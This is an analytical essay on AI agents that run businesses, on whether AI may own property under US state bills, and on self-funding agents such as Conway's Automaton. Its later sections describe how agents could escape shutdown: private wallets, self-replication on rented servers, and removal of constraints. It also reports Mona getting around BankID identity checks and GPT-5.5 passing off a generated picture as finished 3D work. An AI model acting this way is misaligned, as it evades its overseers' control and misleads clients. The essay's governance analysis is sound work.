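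Few financial details have been published. Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by the time of the Bloomberg report, bzh.life writes, and Luna calculated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, so if the $500 means sales, the remaining $250 would have to cover stock and wages, which seems too little. The estimate is more believable if the $500 is what remains after paying for stock. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-September the store had sales but still no profit.

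### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, including hiring staff and ordering supplies (Farrant, 2026, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*). Its early orders included 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

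A person who approved each order would probably have stopped the eggs. The same freedom would let an agent rent a server for itself.

The café's results are somewhat better documented than the store's. By early May it had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an August article from the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 during the months Mona ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the excessive orders. That suggests the choice of model matters a great deal to a shop's finances, but the café was also a few months older by then, and new cafés usually have one-time startup expenses.

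Swedish bureaucracy was an obstacle that the San Francisco store did not face. Signing a contract or applying to an authority in Sweden nearly always requires BankID, an app tied to a personal identity number, which an AI agent can't get. Ynet, citing the Swedish press, reports that Mona found ways around this. Although BankID was not designed to control AI, it comes close to a rule that a named person must be responsible for every contract. A government that wanted such a rule for agents would need to block the workarounds, probably by making companies and authorities refuse requests without a valid identity.

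### Who held the money and who could close the shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have published only part of what an inspector would need to know about the three shops:

| | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the money? | Anthropic does not say who owned the accounts. Claudius could not make payments. | Andon Labs supplied $100,000. Luna can use the bank account and a corporate card. | Andon Labs presumably supplied the budget. Mona pays the suppliers. |
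| Who paid for the model? | Anthropic does not say, though it makes the model. | The Next Web does not say. | Presumably Andon Labs. |
| Where would a surplus go? | Anthropic does not say, though the shop made money in its second phase. | The store has had no profit. One would presumably belong to Andon Labs. | The café had no surplus while it ran on Gemini. One would presumably belong to Andon Labs. |
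| Who could close it? | Anthropic and Andon Labs. | Andon Labs. | Presumably Andon Labs. |

The cost of the model is the least documented item. Axios calls Andon Market "Anthropic-backed", which could mean that Anthropic provides Claude free or at a discount, or that the two companies work together. The café has used models from Google and OpenAI, so Andon Labs probably buys that computing like any other customer. It matters whether these bills are paid from a shop's revenue, because an agent whose shop pays for its computing is a step closer to funding itself.

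Andon Market is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which has the name Claudius chose for its vending business. Andon Labs owns all of Vendings and Stuff, so any profit would stay within the group, although who legally owns the takings is a separate question. Luna's budget would grow only if Andon Labs left the profit in the store's account.

Ynet reports that Andon Labs has so far absorbed losses of tens of thousands of dollars on the two shops without closing either, because it aims to learn how AI runs businesses. Claudius's instructions said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but Luna and Mona have an owner willing to pay for their mistakes. They are far from being able to fund themselves from their earnings. Andon Labs can also end the arrangement quickly, since it holds the store's lease, employs its staff, and can presumably cancel Luna's card, although it might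 still owe the landlord rent.

The power to stop an agent may be hardest to rely on when the agent is profitable. An owner has little reason to keep a losing agent running, unless the losses are part of the purpose, as they are for Andon Labs. The owner of a profitable one would lose income by switching it off, and might also have to close the shop if nobody else could take payments. Anyone writing a rule that relies on this power would need to consider whether the person who holds it would use it, and whether somebody without a share in the profit could use it too.

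A ban that required human approval of each purchase would have allowed Project Vend's second phase but would prohibit Andon Market. A ban that required only one approval, of the goal, would allow both, but it would also allow an agent to fix prices with its neighbor. Luna is fairly safe at present because one company watches it closely and doesn't need the money, and neither ban seems to take account of those conditions.

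On September 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets outside customers use its agents to run companies of any kind, with access to email, phones, banking and web browsers. It is available as a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs acknowledges the risks of autonomous companies that nobody controls and says automated monitoring remains its top priority. But its announcement invited customers to find out how much Pion could make by running other companies. Customers who accept will want a profit, and they may be less interested than Andon Labs in reading the logs.

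## Ownership: who the law says the money belongs to

Luna can spend from Andon Market's bank account but owns none of the money in it. Owning something, or holding legal title to it, means having a right that courts enforce to use it, sell it, and recover it from anyone who takes it. An agent can have custody of money without owning it, just as a shop assistant can hold the key to the till without owning the cash inside.

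Some American legislators want a law that bars AI systems from ever owning property. One advantage of basing a rule on ownership, rather than on permission or custody, is that courts already decide who owns what and can do so without examining how an agent works.

### Software as a tool that binds its user

Only a legal person can own property, but corporations, municipalities and ships all count as legal persons. Under the dominant theory, described in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a legal person is anything the law gives rights or duties, so a legislature could make almost anything a person. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties. Neither theory requires a legal person to be human, but no American law has made an AI system one.

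An agent that orders dog food therefore can't be a party to the sale. The customer is the party under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. UETA was written with online bookshops and carmakers whose computers reordered parts in mind. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing it, and it states that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anybody looked at the transaction.

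Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, gives an example of a purchase going wrong. A customer asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The shop's computer accepts the order. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it, and Ohio's version of the provision, in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, has the same wording. The customer can try to cancel under the act's rules on errors or the general law of mistake. The customer can also try to recover the money from the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility, but can't claim that the agent bought the dog food for itself.

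The drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition to it. The E-SIGN Act, the federal law on electronic signatures, upholds a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A user whose agent had ignored every instruction might argue that its purchases were not attributable to anyone. If a court agreed, no one would be bound by the contract, even if the shop had already delivered the goods.

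### Ohio House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in Ohio in September 2025 that would make that argument harder. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare all AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. It would also bar the law from recognizing an AI system as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system generates or manages, or that is "otherwise associated" with it, would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

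No agent could violate this clause, because an agent owns nothing under present law and would own nothing under the bill, even if it signs payments from a million-dollar wallet. The bill does not penalize leaving the wallet's key with the agent or require anyone to take it away. The clause determines who gets the money. It treats the retailer's agent and the student's freelancing agent from the opening example alike, since the rented hour belongs to the retailer and the freelance income belongs to the student.

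The bill would still help courts in some disputes. A student who told a tax inspector or an unpaid supplier that the money was the agent's would be wrong. Any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void, and the owner or user who directed or employed it would be responsible for any harm. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the Ohio legislature's research office, that this applies even when somebody has misused the system. Owners would also have to properly oversee any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and a court could treat a failure to do so as negligence.

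The clause needs rewording. If a bank's AI system manages a customer's $20,000 in savings, the clause, read literally, attributes the savings to the bank because the bank operates the system. The words "development, deployment, or operation" can also refer to different people, so the company that trained the freelancing agent's model could claim the student's earnings. A court would probably reject both readings, but limiting the clause to assets without another owner would avoid the problem.

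Another clause bars AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would void Seymour Cash's appointment as chief executive of Claudius's shop and might also take away Luna's title of store manager. Luna's orders for candles would presumably still bind Andon Labs if the store were in Ohio, because the bill adds new sections to Ohio law without changing the state's version of UETA.

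### Four enacted laws, and the bills behind them

None of the four laws that states have enacted has a clause about AI systems owning property. They deal with personhood or the definition of "person", which determines who can own property, since only a legal person can. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, counts all four as bans. According to Liebman, though, North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition before passing its bill and kept only a general definition.

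| State | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's statutes |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from "person" |
| Ohio | In committee as of July 2026 | Denies AI title to property and gives the assets to the responsible person |
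| Missouri | Not enacted as of September 2026 | Has nearly the same property clause as Ohio's bill |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, not enacted | Would bar personhood for AI |

The Ohio House held three hearings on *House Bill 469* in October and November 2025, and its page for the bill listed no committee vote as of July 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends at the end of the year. Missouri's *HB 1746* differs mainly in giving the assets to "a human individual or a legally recognized organization", which makes it clearer that a company can be the owner. Wisconsin considered a similar bill but did not enact it.

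Tennessee's House passed its measure 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March, but it went no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas. Few legislators seem to object to these bills, perhaps because the bills take away nothing that an AI system now has.

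### An owner who has died

Suppose the student who launched the freelancing agent dies in March. The agent has $4,000 in its wallet, earns about $200 a month, and spends $30 of that on its server. Apart from the agent's own copy, the wallet's key was stored only on the student's laptop, which a relative has erased and sold. That relative is settling the student's estate (the property and debts left behind) and has never heard of the agent.

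The $4,000 belongs to the estate and will pass to the heirs, or usually to the state if there are none. It is less clear whether the agent's later contracts bind anyone. UETA counts an estate as a person, so an estate can be bound, but it is doubtful that an estate "uses" a machine nobody connected with it knows about. Ohio's bill has a similar gap, because the student was the person responsible for operating the agent and nobody has clearly taken over.

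In July, a program the agent wrote deletes a client's records, which costs the client $10,000. The client sues the estate and wins. The court can award the client everything in the wallet, but the relative has no key and can't hand it over. Circle, the company that issues the coins, could freeze them. That would stop the agent from spending them, but the client might still not be paid. Shutting down the server might destroy the last copy of the key. Until somebody freezes the coins or shuts down the server, the agent keeps taking jobs and paying its bills as it did when the student was alive.

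The client would probably fare better if a company such as Coinbase held the key, since a court can order a company to pay. Legal title is useful here only when someone within the court's reach has custody. If the operator had set up the agent anonymously, the client would face the same problem from the first day and would have no estate to sue.

### A director who signs everything

Suppose instead that the student is alive, forms a company to own the T-shirt shop, and pays a neighbor $100 a month to be the company's only director. The agent drafts the contracts, the tax forms and the minutes of meetings that never happened, and the neighbor signs them all without reading them.

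The company is a legal person, so it can own the shop's money. Idaho's law, as reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), expressly preserves the legal status of corporations. Ohio's bar on AI directors doesn't apply because the director is human. The sponsors of Tennessee's law cited AI systems serving as chief executives as one reason for it, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but an agent acting through a nominal human director has the same power without the title.

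Company law requires directors to take care, but they generally owe that duty to the company, and the student who owns it is content. An outsider might have a claim under Ohio's oversight clause, since its definition of an owner covers anyone who "exercises authority" over an AI system. The neighbor arguably does so by signing, and signing without ever reading anything looks like poor oversight.

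If the shop's ink burns customers' skin and they win $50,000 from a company with $3,000, the rest has to come from the neighbor or the student. Ohio's bill would let claimants collect from the people behind a company if they showed that somebody had deliberately underfunded it or used its structure to avoid liability. Claimants could also collect by showing that a parent company or key stakeholder had "exercised direct control" over decisions about the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. This last test favors a student who never looks at the shop over one who supervises it closely, though a safety rule should encourage supervision. The duty of oversight requires supervision, so a court would have to reconcile the two.

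### Should an AI system be able to own anything?

AI Frontiers argues that denying AI systems any legal status could make harm harder to remedy. When an autonomous agent commits a crime, it may be difficult to prove that a particular person was at fault. If the agent were a legal person with assets, a victim could sue it, and a judge could take its money or cut off its computing. Corporations are legal persons that own property and pay fines, even though they aren't conscious.

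Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarizes, have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful because the legal system could then hold them accountable. Their reasoning depends on the agent having something to lose. Suppose an agent could steal $2,000 with a 50% chance of getting caught. If it owns nothing and only has to return the money when caught, it gains $1,000 on average. If a court would also confiscate $10,000 that the agent owns, it loses $4,000 on average.

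This deterrent would work only on an agent that plans ahead and wants to keep its money, and nobody has shown that legal incentives would influence an AI system this way. It would also weaken quickly if the agent could move its savings to a wallet that no court can reach. It is strongest for agents that are already rich, but a ban on acquisition is supposed to keep agents from becoming rich. AI Frontiers acknowledges that property rights might help a rogue agent accumulate wealth and power, but adds that a sufficiently powerful agent might do so without them.

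Supporters of the bans worry instead that companies will escape liability by blaming their software. California has addressed part of that problem without changing property law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A claimant still has to find a defendant.

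Maritime law offers a compromise for cases like the dead student's. In the United States, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and the court can seize and sell the ship even if its owner never appears. A legislature could similarly allow lawsuits against an agent's wallet without giving the agent any right to keep its contents. Liebman's account of the bundle theory is compatible with this, since an entity could bear one legal duty without the rest of the bundle. The court would still need someone who could move the money.

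Others want agents to own assets for economic reasons. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which agents have their own wallets and trade as "economic peers" of humans. Xu accepts that nobody can sue an agent, and would replace the courts with programs on a blockchain. A buyer's agent deposits the payment, and the program releases it when the seller's agent proves it has done the work. Agents with good records could pledge their reputation in place of collateral.

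That could work for a purchase between two agents that both chose to use the program. It would not help a stranger whom one of them harmed, and an agent with a bad record could start again under a new key. Xu objects that agents acting through shell companies or trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. For anyone drafting a ban, that dependence is the main appeal of present law, even when the human is only the neighbor who signs.

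The remaining objection to the exclusion laws is that they are premature. Tony Rost, who runs an organization concerned with AI consciousness, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that none of them expires or requires a later review. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. Much of his case concerns whether AI systems might one day have experiences, which bears more on the clauses declaring them nonsentient than on the property clauses, since companies can own property without having experiences. Whether a legislature passes a property clause now or later seems to matter little. Courts already treat AI systems as owning nothing, and a legislature could amend its statute later to try limited ownership, though AI Frontiers warns that laws are hard to undo once they pass.

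AI Frontiers favors narrower restrictions, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Such a ban would restrict what an agent can do with money, regardless of who owns it. It would end Andon Market in its present form, since Luna pays the store's suppliers, but it would not cover the freelancing agent's cryptocurrency wallet.

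## Self-funding: agents whose earnings pay for their own operation

The student's freelancing agent kept running after the student died because it was self-funding, meaning that it used its own earnings to pay for the computing and services it ran on. Those earnings belonged to the student's estate. Whether a rule against self-funding applied would depend on where the money for the server came from, regardless of who owned the money or had once approved the payments.

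### Profit, self-funding and independence

A business can be profitable without its agent funding itself. Suppose the T-shirt shop makes a profit of $500 a month and sends it all to its owner, who pays for the AI model with a personal card. An agent can also fund itself in a shop that loses money, for example by paying for its model from the day's sales and leaving the rent unpaid for as long as the landlord allows.

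An agent is independent if it can keep running without any particular person's help or consent, and money is only part of this. Somebody could prepay five years of server rental for an agent that earns nothing, and it would run unattended until the rental expired. An agent that pays every bill from its earnings may still have an operator who reads its logs each morning and can switch it off.

An agent can run a profitable business without funding itself. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, wrote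 a marketing plan and proposed prices. If the service earned the $20,000, the money would go to Mollick. The agent would fund itself only if it could use some of the subscription revenue to pay for its own model.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues treat self-funding as one part of what makes an agent self-sovereign. On their definition, such an agent has four properties:

- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a person watching in real time.
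- Resource autonomy: it can gain, manage and spend enough money or computing to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, which makes it hard for any single party to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behavior, strategies or tools as circumstances change.

They expect agents to gain these properties gradually, and they divide the path into four levels.

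| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks under supervision | Its sponsor, who supplies the accounts, computing and money |
| 2 | Hold and spend its own funds, and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it, or the provider of an account it needs |
| 3 | Start new copies of itself faster than others can remove them | Changes in markets or platform rules that ruin its way of earning |
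| 4 | Test and adopt changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single party |

Qu and colleagues describe agents that pursue a goal their developer gave them, such as earning steadily or surviving for a long time, and don't rewrite it. The student could therefore create one by asking for it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet, but think they are possible in the near term because most of the parts already exist.

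### When an agent breaks even

An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its operating costs. Qu and colleagues write the condition as follows:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's total revenue over a period such as a month, and E[R] is the average it can expect. Inference is the cost of running the AI model. Tools are outside services the agent pays for, cloud is its server and storage, and transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. Retries are the computing it wastes on failed attempts.

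Suppose the freelancing agent earns $200 a month and spends $90 on the model, $10 on tools, $30 on the server, $1 on transaction fees and $19 on repeating work that went wrong. Its earnings cover its $150 in costs, with $50 left over.

The formula works for an agent that sells services, but it leaves out the cost of goods. A shop that buys goods for $2,900 a month, sells them for $3,000, and spends $400 on computing and fees would satisfy the condition while losing $300 a month. For a shop, R has to mean sales minus the cost of the goods sold.

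Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose the freelancing agent has costs of $150 every month and earns $300 in half of all months and nothing in the others, so its expected revenue equals its costs. If it starts with $150 in reserve, there is a 25% chance that it earns nothing in its first two months and can't pay the second month's bills. With $1,500, it could survive ten months in a row without income. Qu and colleagues accordingly expect these agents to keep reserves, so a self-funding agent has a reason to accumulate money even if its only goal is to stay online.

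There is little evidence that agents break even. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax's claim that one of its models costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, running an agent all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 before other costs. Both the developer and MiniMax had something to promote, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

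### What freelance work would pay

The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence about revenue. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. The work includes logos, animations, floor plans, sound editing and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was $632.60.

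*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%. According to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 led the November 10, 2026 ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Gemini 4 Argon at 17.1%.

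These scores allow a rough test of whether a freelancing agent would break even. Suppose an agent takes on projects at random, and the client pays the human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest. The table compares the agent's expected income per project with the most the testers let an agent spend on a project. The July limit is $150, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives for Claude Fable 5. The table assumes the same limit for November.

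| Date | Best score | Spending limit per project | Expected income, $200 project | Expected income, $632.60 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $5 | $16 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $83 | $261 |

An agent that spent the full amount each time would have lost money on both projects until November. It would still lose $67 on the $200 project but make $111 on the larger one. At a 41.3% success rate and a cost of $150, it breaks even at a price of about $363. This assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that took humans longer.

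A real agent could do better than these figures by choosing its jobs. Scale AI found that early successes were concentrated in sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, and an agent that took only such jobs might succeed more often and spend much less than $150. Qu and colleagues similarly argue, against critics who think agents will never cover their costs, that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work or only some of the time.

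But the index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. The testers hand the agent a brief and the files, whereas a freelancer has to find and persuade clients, answer their questions and get paid. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole digital professions. Epoch AI, the research institute where they work, still rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

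*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This result is a useful check on the 41.3% figure because both came out in the same month.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from the 3D model it was supposed to build. A self-funding agent that relied on such a judge would deliver the picture as finished work, and the client would want a refund after opening the 3D file.

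### Why a level 2 agent can still lose its server

Even if the freelancing agent finds enough work to break even and has $4,000 in a wallet that only it can sign for, the cloud provider can stop it by shutting down the machine it runs on. Qu and colleagues call this dependence on a host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, the "choke point" of level 2.

If an agent rents access to its AI model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the company can close the account. The agent's software would then keep running with nothing to make its decisions. Having money doesn't help unless the agent arranges another supplier before it loses access.

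An agent reaches level 3 by making such arrangements. It rents other machines, copies its instructions, memory and keys to them, and treats each machine as replaceable. Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race in which agents must start new copies faster than others remove them. If ten copies exist, and agents start four a week while cloud providers remove three, there will be 20 copies after ten weeks. If the providers removed five a week instead, none would be left after ten weeks.

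The race assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time. If all the copies use the same model company, it might be able to cut them all off at once. Replication also costs money, so whoever controls the money has some control over the number of copies. Qu and colleagues describe three ways for copies to share money with their developer:

- With independent wallets, each copy keeps what it earns, and the developer has no control over it and no income from it.
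- With a shared wallet, every copy pays into and spends from one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can take the profit, or hinder the copies by withdrawing the funds.
- With two wallets per copy, each copy keeps a private balance for its own costs. When the balance passes a set amount, the copy sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer, like a tax.

Suppose three copies of an agent each have $400 a month to spare. Under the shared wallet, $1,200 a month goes into one account, and the developer can empty it if the copies start doing harm. Any copy that has the key can also empty it, including one that has malfunctioned. Under the two-wallet arrangement, if each copy keeps $1,000 and then sends on half its surplus, the developer receives $600 a month but can't access the private balances, so the copies could go on paying their bills after the developer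 had disowned them.

Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early because they give the developer a reason to build such agents. They also argue that a developer seeking a profit might give up control, because platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, and an agent that depends less on any single platform may earn more reliably. This seems right for a developer who worries more about losing an account than about what the agent might do. The shared wallet would suit a more cautious developer and would also give a court someone to approach.

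### One shop with three sets of bills

An AI agent might run a small online shop for a company. Each month the shop takes in $3,000, pays $2,200 for stock, $100 in fees and $300 for the model, and has $400 left. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, $300 would pay for 25 million tokens read and 2.5 million written.

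After paying for stock, the shop has $800 to cover $400 of costs. If stock and fees fell in proportion to sales, it could still pay for the model with sales of about $1,290 a month. The way the company arranges the payments affects its power to stop the agent but not these figures.

| | Company pays the bills | Agent has a capped card | Agent has its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the takings go? | The company's bank account | The company's bank account | A wallet only the agent can sign for |
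| Who pays $300 for the model? | The company | The agent, with a company card limited to $300 a month for computing | The agent |
| Who has the remaining $400? | The company | The company | The agent has custody |
| Who can cut off the money? | The company or its bank | The company, its bank or the card issuer | Circle, if the money is in USDC |
| What happens if everyone at the company stops paying attention? | The agent stops when a bill goes unpaid | The agent runs until the card expires or the account is empty | The agent runs as long as it can pay and its host doesn't intervene |

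If a company pays for its agent's model manually, somebody has to act each month to keep the agent running. Automatic payments remove that safeguard, much as paying from the agent's own wallet would, although the company and its bank can still stop the payments.

The capped card lets the agent pay for its own computing from the shop's earnings, so the agent is self-funding in a limited sense. The company can cancel the card in a few minutes and see each payment on the statement. But the cap doesn't fully determine what the agent buys. If the agent switched to a cheaper model that cost $250 a month, it could spend $30 of the difference on a second server. Limiting the card to one named supplier would prevent that, as long as the supplier didn't also sell servers.

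If the agent has its own wallet, it saves $400 a month. After a year it has $4,800, enough to pay for the model for 16 months without selling anything. Even if the company closed the shop's website, cancelled its supplier accounts and told customers to stop paying, the agent would still have its savings. The company can shut the agent down if it rents the server the agent runs on, but if the agent has rented its own, the company has to find the host and persuade it to act.

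A rule against self-funding would treat the card and the wallet alike, because in both cases the agent pays for its own computing from the shop's earnings. But the company with the card keeps nearly as much control as a company that pays the bills itself, because the power to stop the agent depends much more on who has access to the savings and the server than on who makes the monthly payment.

It is already technically possible for an agent to control its own wallet. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a "Funding Agent" that runs in a sealed computing environment, and the company claims that private keys created there are never visible to any human. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the agent funds itself, because an agent with sole control of its key can still depend on money that people send it.

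### Automaton

Automaton, a program that Conway Research published in early 2026, is an open attempt to build self-funding agents. Its creator, Sigil Wen, wants agents that earn their own living, copy themselves and improve without a human operator. The project's public description, also titled *Automaton*, begins by complaining that the most capable AI systems can't buy a $5 server, register a domain name or pay for the computer they run on. It argues that people have built minds that can think for themselves but haven't let them act for themselves.

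Xu similarly argues that agents that depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". But this dependence also makes today's agents easy to stop.

Each agent, which the project calls an automaton, starts with its own wallet and an instruction from the person who created it. It then repeatedly decides what to do, acts and looks at the result. Conway Research says of the agent, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agent's balance determines which of four states it is in. In the normal state, it uses the best available models. As money runs short, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, then uses as little computing as it can while "seeking any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

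Conway Research describes no cap on what an automaton may spend. The four states slow an automaton's spending when its balance is low, but they would not restrict one that had earned $50,000. A spending limit like Coinbase's applies at any balance.

The software logs every change an automaton makes to itself, and the creator has the right to inspect these changes. Conway Research lists tools that let creators view an automaton's status and logs and send it money. Inspecting a log helps only if somebody can act on what they find, but the description gives the creator no explicit right to halt the agent or take back its funds. A creator who runs the automaton on a personal computer can turn off the computer, but one whose automaton runs on Conway's servers may need Conway's help to stop it.

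The creator's authority becomes less clear when an automaton makes a copy. The parent rents a new environment, puts money in the copy's own wallet and writes its starting instruction. Conway Research calls the copy a sovereign agent and, as with the parent, lets its creator inspect it. But the parent created the copy, so "creator" might mean the parent rather than the person who launched the parent. In Qu and colleagues' classification, a copy with its own wallet fits the independent-wallet model, which leaves the developer the least control.

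Automatons also have a short constitution that they can't edit and that every copy inherits. It forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into other systems, and it allows only honest work that others pay for voluntarily. An automaton must accept its own end rather than break the rule against harm. If the models follow these rules, they won't commit the scams and cybercrime that safety researchers fear.

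The rest of the design works against the requirement to do "honest work". Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal or borderline work pays better, and that safety training reduces this risk without removing it. An automaton has the strongest incentive to take such work when it is about to run out of money. Conway Research also expects "selection pressure" to decide which lines of copies survive. Copies can differ in ways that affect earnings, as selection requires, because parents write new instructions for them and automatons can edit their own code. A line that interpreted "honest work" loosely might outlast a more scrupulous one.

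Wen published the code under a license that lets anyone use and change it, and he invites improvements. Critics can therefore read the rules and see how the agents are supposed to work. The constitution binds only the agents that receive it, so anyone who copies the code can remove the constitution before launching their own automaton.

*Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, makes a different criticism of the project, describing Automaton as an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system". Automatons run on Conway Cloud, a service that rents AI agents servers and access to models such as Claude and GPT without requiring a human account. The post is a weak source, but its criticism fits Conway Research's own description.

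Automatons can therefore copy and modify themselves, as at levels 3 and 4, while keeping the choke point of level 2. If a parent and its copies all run on Conway Cloud, Conway could presumably switch them off together, however quickly they multiply. Critics who want truly independent agents see this as a flaw, but it gives a regulator one place to intervene. The safeguard's weakness is that Conway would lose money by switching off automatons that pay it.

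Whether automatons earn enough to cover their own operating costs is hard to establish. Wen announced that he had bought more servers because Conway Cloud was expanding, but this is his own account and he gave no figures. Demand for servers could also grow because people are paying for their automatons themselves. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen is deliberately vague about which ways of earning work. He explains that agents with a profitable approach, for example on the betting site Polymarket or in selling software, don't disclose it, just as human traders don't.

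That may be true, but there would be the same silence if hardly any automatons were profitable. Wen expects most to fail and a few to do very well, as startups do. He also expects agents eventually to outnumber people as computing gets cheaper. TBPN Digest says agents might instead waste their users' money on mistaken purchases, and notes that Conway had announced no funding or company structure.

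Independent evidence of self-funding should be obtainable. Conway Research registers each automaton on Base, and the wallet serves as the agent's identity. An analyst could add up what a wallet received from anyone other than its creator and compare that with the agent's bills. This could overstate earnings, since a creator could pose as a customer by paying from another wallet. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Using a strict test, Hodge found only about $150,000 of x402 payments from likely agents of any kind, which suggests that the automatons' total spending through that channel was small.

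Older examples are also inconclusive. A BBC headline in 2025 described Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, as a crypto millionaire. Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually issuing memecoins. That income depends on buyers staying interested, and one change in a platform's rules could end it.

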